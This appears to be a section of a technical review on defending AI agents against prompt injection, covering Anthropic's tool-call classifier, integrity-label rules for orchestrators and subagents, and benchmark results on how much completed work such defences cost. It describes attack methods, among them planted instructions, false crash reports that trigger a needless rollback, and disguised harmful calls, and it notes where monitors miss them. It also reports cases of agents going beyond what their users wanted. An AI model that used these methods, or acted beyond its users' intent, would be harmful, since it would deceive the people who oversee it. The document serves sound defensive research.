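In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the 95% confidence interval for that last rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed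 to have the branch's history overwritten.

Later tests were more favourable. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But with it off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test is weak evidence of the classifier's effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a deployment to users is such a change.

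Anthropic also runs the classifier at both ends of a delegation. When an orchestrator hands a task to a subagent, the classifier can block the task. It has to check then because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message inside the subagent, where any task would look as if the user had authorised it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the reply, with a warning above it.

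The second check cannot endorse the reply because it examines the subagent's actions, and a subagent that honestly summarises a dozen false crash reports has taken no suspicious action. No warning appears, and the orchestrator requests the rollback. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments unless the user has authorised them, so it checks for authorisation and finds the maintainers' instruction to roll back if the reports describe a crash. It can confirm that the maintainers wanted a rollback under that condition, but it cannot check whether the condition is true because it has not been given the reports.

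## What the rules cost in completed work

Any rule strict enough to stop a stranger from causing a deployment will also stop some deployments that the maintainers want. For the release orchestrator's ten jobs, the rules alone determine these losses. They are harder to isolate in benchmarks, because real models also fail for reasons unrelated to integrity.

### Counting the ten jobs

If every label is correct, the model makes no mistakes, nobody attacks and no endorsement is available, an orchestrator can complete at most seven jobs under strict integrity, the low-water mark or labels on single values (with the strictest policy): the four code jobs and the three summary jobs. The version and rollback jobs fail under all three. Under the low-water mark, the orchestrator can complete all seven by doing the code jobs first or by starting afresh for each job.

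A single low-water-mark orchestrator that reads every reply and takes the jobs in random order does much worse. A code job finishes only if it comes before all six jobs with Low replies. Each of those seven jobs is equally likely to come first, so the code job's chance is 1/7. The three summary jobs finish in any order, which makes the average

3 + 4 × 1/7 = 3 + 4/7 ≈ 3.6 jobs.

In 60% of the possible orders, a Low job comes first and no code job finishes. For c code jobs and ℓ jobs with Low replies, of which p can finish at Low, an average of p + c/(ℓ + 1) jobs finish. An orchestrator with nine code jobs and one summary job would finish 5.5 of its ten jobs on average, so a single Low job would keep nearly half the work from finishing.

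Endorsement raises the ceiling, and each job it adds gives somebody new influence over a High object.

| Arrangement | Jobs finished, at most | What the added jobs expose |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three rules without endorsement | 7 | No High object, though a planted comment can still distort a public summary |
| The same, with a certified check of version numbers | 9 | An outsider can choose among the versions that pass the check |
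| The same, with an endorsed yes-or-no reply about the crash | 10 | Enough false reports can withdraw a working release |
| A maintainer's approval instead of the yes-or-no reply | 10 | A maintainer who doesn't reproduce the crash can approve a needless rollback |

These ceilings assume that the orchestrator doesn't read the summaries. If it reads them under the low-water mark, endorsement helps little. Even when the version numbers and the crash verdict arrive as High values, a privileged job can run only if it comes before all three summaries. In a random order, each of the seven privileged jobs has a 1/4 chance of doing so, which gives an average of 3 + 7/4, or 4.75 completed jobs. Keeping the three unimportant summaries out of the orchestrator's context increases completed work more than all the endorsements together.

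The count also gives every job equal weight. The rollback is only one job in ten, but if a release is crashing on users' machines, the maintainers would probably give up all three summaries to have it withdrawn.

### One label or many: results on AgentDojo

The proportions of the ten jobs are invented, so the share of real work lost to the rules has to be measured. Most researchers measure it on AgentDojo, whose 97 user tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, planted as an instruction in data that the agent will read. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The first check gives the utility, and the second gives the attack success rate.

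Costa and colleagues used it to compare an ordinary agent, the same agent with one label for its whole context, and FIDES, which labels each value separately. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives utility without attacks, averaged over five runs.

| Tasks | No rule | One context label | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
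| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Mean of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The single context label is the low-water mark, and it halved the agent's utility. But no injection succeeded against either system with a rule once Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent. Travel is the exception because the single label seldom blocked anything there. Many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks.

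FIDES scores about 34 points lower than the ordinary agent on task completion. It loses about 24 points because GPT-4o confuses the names of hidden variables or fails to query them, and about 11 because the policy engine refuses a call. With the policy checks switched off, it still averaged only 60.6%. The loss from mishandled variables is smaller with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES without checks came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent.

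Even a perfect model would have some actions refused. The policies in this test check the tool call but mostly not its arguments, so such a model could count on finishing every data-independent task. Nearly all the office and travel tasks are data-independent, but little more than half of the banking and Slack tasks are. The same policies would let nine of the ten release jobs finish, because they would accept an unchecked version number. Fewer tasks could be finished in a project that also required High arguments.

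AgentDojo's scores are slightly too high for every system. A version of FIDES that could not read hidden data still completed some tasks that seem to require reading it, either because it guessed a missing value or because the task counted doing nothing as success.

### Newer models still meet the same refusals

Zhou and colleagues ran the 21 Slack tasks with much newer models. They compared CaMeL, which plans everything in advance, with their own system, ELBA, under a low-water-mark policy. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when there were no attacks.

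| Model | ELBA, no policy | ELBA, with policy | CaMeL, no policy | CaMeL, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Across the four models, the policy cut ELBA's task completion rate from 76% to 44% and CaMeL's from 73% to 24%. The sample was only 21 tasks, but ELBA also completed more than CaMeL in larger runs with attacks, finishing 40 to 52 of 105 cases while CaMeL finished 22 to 30. Greater ability evidently doesn't help an agent when the task requires a privileged action based on a stranger's message.

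CaMeL's best-known result is much higher. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. The 77% covers the whole benchmark, which is mostly office and travel tasks, and these rarely depend on the content of the data. The lower results are a better guide for an orchestrator whose work resembles the Slack tasks.

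*SPA*, which also checks a complete plan before running it, reports a loss between the two. Enforcement lowered its utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0% and cut attack success to zero. Most of the rejected plans passed a Low tool output to an action that required a higher integrity level, as the version jobs do. SPA never returns a rejected plan to its planner for revision. This removes one way for an attacker to influence the next plan, but it also means that a task fails even when the planner could have fixed the mistake.

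Defences that ignore provenance can reduce completed work as much. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task, but doesn't record where the arguments came from. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the first eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. Under attack, Progent lowered attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but also lowered utility from 45.2% to 27.1%. On the office tasks, utility fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attack had succeeded even without Progent.

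Many tasks fail for reasons other than refusals. Santos-Grueiro ran 400 programming tasks through a system that checks the authority for every change. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 they produced output that the software could not parse, in 61 the system refused a change that lacked authorisation, and in 35 the change went ahead but didn't solve the problem. No unauthorised change got through. Only 36% of the failures were refusals, so comparing a guarded agent's score with a perfect 100% would greatly exaggerate how much completed work is lost to the guard.

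### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo's tasks are short, and the user's request usually determines the steps. "Pay the bill" means reading a file and sending money, whatever the file contains. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring an agent to change its plan as it goes. Costa and colleagues' categories put about 20 in the data-dependent group. On either count, most of the benchmark suits a system that makes its plan before it starts.

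AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, is a harder alternative to AgentDojo. It has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. The average task involves three applications and takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Every task also contains a useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a system that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The results below are for GPT-4o, with utility measured without attacks.

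| Defence | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25.0%, but CaMeL scored zero with all four main models. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score to its fixed program, which cannot respond to an unexpected login page.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, leaves CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. It also classifies the user as leaving the action open in 12 of the 60 tasks, a parameter in 30, and neither in 18. A fixed plan should complete at least a few of those 18, so missing policies probably also contributed to the zero.

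The same sorting suggests how an integrity rule might affect completed work. Jobs that leave an action open (the rollback job) or a parameter open (the version jobs) make up 30% of the release orchestrator's work. Such tasks make up 70% of AgentDyn and 65% of its GitHub tasks. Not all of them end in a privileged action based on Low data, so the rule wouldn't necessarily block 70% of AgentDyn's tasks. But the higher share suggests that a ceiling of seven completed jobs in ten is optimistic for an agent with open-ended work.

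Developers can recover some of the work lost to refusals, without relaxing the rule, by telling the agent what it may still do. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that suggests a remedy when it blocks an action and can continue the work in a child branch. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks, it completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks across three models, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. On a separate benchmark, utility dropped to 35.0% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the branches, while attack success stayed at zero.

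### People interrupted

A blocked job can still be completed if somebody approves it, but that person then has to review the request. If each blocked release job produces one question, the maintainers answer three questions in every ten jobs under strict integrity, and one if a certified version check is added. A low-water-mark orchestrator working in random order would ask 6.4 on average, most of them about code jobs that no outsider had influenced. People catch fewer dangerous requests as the prompts accumulate, so those unnecessary questions also make the maintainers' review of the rollback less reliable.

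Benchmarks mostly don't measure how often these rules make an agent stop for confirmation. In Li and colleagues' first trials, agents often stopped to ask for it, for instance before requesting a one-time password by email, and the unfinished tasks lowered utility. The researchers then instructed every agent to complete its tasks without asking. This makes the scores comparable, but CaMeL's policies rely on asking for confirmation when a value is untrusted. A system that scores zero on such a test may be useless, or it may have needed only one answer. Narisetty and colleagues propose that evaluations report how often a defence asks for endorsement, alongside utility and attack success.

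The rules also require work before the agent starts. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of consequential action with 149 fields, and the programs that validate values needed 141 tests. The first review found 18 faults, nine of them serious, such as approval fields that accepted ordinary prose. A project with three or four privileged actions would have much less to write, which is a practical reason to keep an orchestrator's authority narrow.

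### Computation added

Nearly all the added computation comes from extra calls to language models, which extract values, write policies or revise plans.

| System | Reported overhead |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent |
| ELBA | About three times CaMeL's running time |
| Progent, in the replication | About 15 times as many model calls per task |

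ELBA writes new programs in response to what it finds, which makes it slower than CaMeL but lets it complete more tasks. Retries after failed type checks account for little of the delay, as they took 3.4% of the running time. Costa and colleagues give no overall figure for FIDES, but they note that each question to the quarantined model adds a turn and that they had not yet tried combining several questions into one.

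Tighter control can also save computation. In Zhou and colleagues' bibliography test, the ordinary agent used about four times as many model calls as ELBA and 65 times as many input tokens. ELBA's model wrote a short program to sort and filter the records, whereas the ordinary agent had to read its search results. An orchestrator that passes forty long replies by reference would save tokens in the same way.

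For most projects these multiples matter less than the refusals, because a release job that costs three times as much in tokens still gets done, and the maintainers can decide whether it was worth the money.

### From single agents to hierarchies

AgentDojo gives one agent both the untrusted reading and the privileged tools, and resets everything before each task. This is like using a fresh orchestrator for each of the ten jobs, which can finish seven. It doesn't capture the damage that one Low reply does to all later work, and in that respect it understates how much work a long-running orchestrator would lose under the low-water mark. SPA's designers built a version with several linked requests, in which enforcement cut utility from 62.5% to 35.3%. Later requests still retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases, against 95.4% without enforcement, so hiding stored results from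 the planner was not the main cause of the drop.

Testing a single agent can also overstate how many tasks the rules block, because a hierarchy can divide the reading among agents. ELBA's Slack results are the closest available measurement of this effect, since its agents read all outside data through subagents whose labels fall separately. Under enforcement, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL but still lost about four in ten of those it could complete without a policy. Delegation reduces the number of tasks lost, but it doesn't help when a task's last step depends on what the subagent read.

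*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a hierarchy's shape with a simulation that uses no language model. Each simulated task consists of up to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. Certain calls introduce a restrictive label. Agents pass results along the shortest path, and every agent on the path keeps the label permanently. The simulation measures the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it. In the paper, the label marks sensitive data, but a Low integrity label would spread by the same rule.

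In a star arrangement, every message passes through an orchestrator. With five tool-using agents and four labelled calls out of 20, the star had about five percentage points more restricted calls than an ideal arrangement with direct links wherever the task needs them, and a two-branch hierarchy had about four points more. Adding agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the label-introducing tools to the same few agents. The finding about grouping tools supports a separate Low orchestrator for the public summaries.

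Direct links between all agents performed as well as the ideal, but somebody has to monitor them. Twenty fully connected agents have 190 links, compared with 20 links in a star with 20 agents. Opaque references, which the simulation doesn't include, would remove the star's main disadvantage with less monitoring.

Five points is almost certainly too low for the release orchestrator. In the simulation, the agent at the centre only relays messages and holds no tools, so its own label never blocks anything. The release orchestrator holds the merge and deployment tools, and under the low-water mark a single Low message would disable both. Gregory and colleagues also found that even the ideal arrangement lost a good deal, and concluded that design alone is not enough and that systems need a safe way to relax labels. More precise labels would help too. On AgentDojo, the method of Xu and colleagues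 removed more of the unnecessary labels than seven rival methods, the best of which removed 38.3%, but the monitor still refuses a call if even one Low label remains.

Ji and colleagues found no loss of completed work when they tested an actual multi-agent system. They report that SEAgent raised the share of goals achieved by up to 10.7% and cut token use by more than 38%. These gains more likely come from the way SEAgent selects which parts of earlier conversations each agent receives than from its access control. The result suggests that a narrow rule can have little effect on completed work when the work seldom needs the forbidden path. It doesn't show that a Biba rule would have no effect, because SEAgent's policies block only particular dangerous paths between agents and tools.

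### Attackers who adapt

The security benefit in these comparisons has become hard to measure. In Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests, all four models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attack pairings with no policy in force, so a defence that scores zero attack success on such a test may have contributed nothing. *APPA* leaves AgentDojo out partly for this reason.

Fixed attacks have proved a poor test of defences that train the model or screen its text. Narisetty and colleagues recount a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success near zero. Attackers who knew each defence and adapted their text to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A rule outside the model is different, because rewording a text does not change its label. Two tests give some evidence about how much that helps.

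| Test | What the attacker could do | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, fixed attack | Plant a standard instruction | 4.2% |
| Progent, adapted attack | Disguise the harmful call as a routine step that the user had already approved | 2.6% |
| ELBA without a policy | Make any subagent that reads the planted text obey it | 16% to 42%, depending on the model |
| ELBA with the low-water mark | The same | 0 of 2,940 runs |

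The adapted attack on Progent targeted its weakest part, the language model that updates the rules. It did worse than the standard attack, possibly because the polite wording used to disguise it also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues caution that they tried one handwritten template on a weak model, and that an attacker who optimised the text by computer might succeed.

The ELBA test is more informative because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Whenever a subagent received planted text, Zhou and colleagues replaced its whole prompt with that text, as if the injection had worked perfectly. The policy still stopped every attack, as the low-water mark theorem predicts when the labels are right. In the same runs, agents completed 40% to 48% of their tasks with the policy, compared with 67% to 76% without it. Protection from a subagent that an outsider fully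 controls therefore meant completing about 28 fewer tasks in every hundred.

Neither test included attacks that get a false label accepted, talk a person into an endorsement, or do harm using only actions the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test the last kind next. The false crash reports are attacks of that kind, and a benchmark like this could easily miss them because it counts an attack when the agent pursues a goal the user never set. If the orchestrator accepts a false "yes" and withdraws a working release, it has followed the maintainers' instructions, and the run could count as a completed task.
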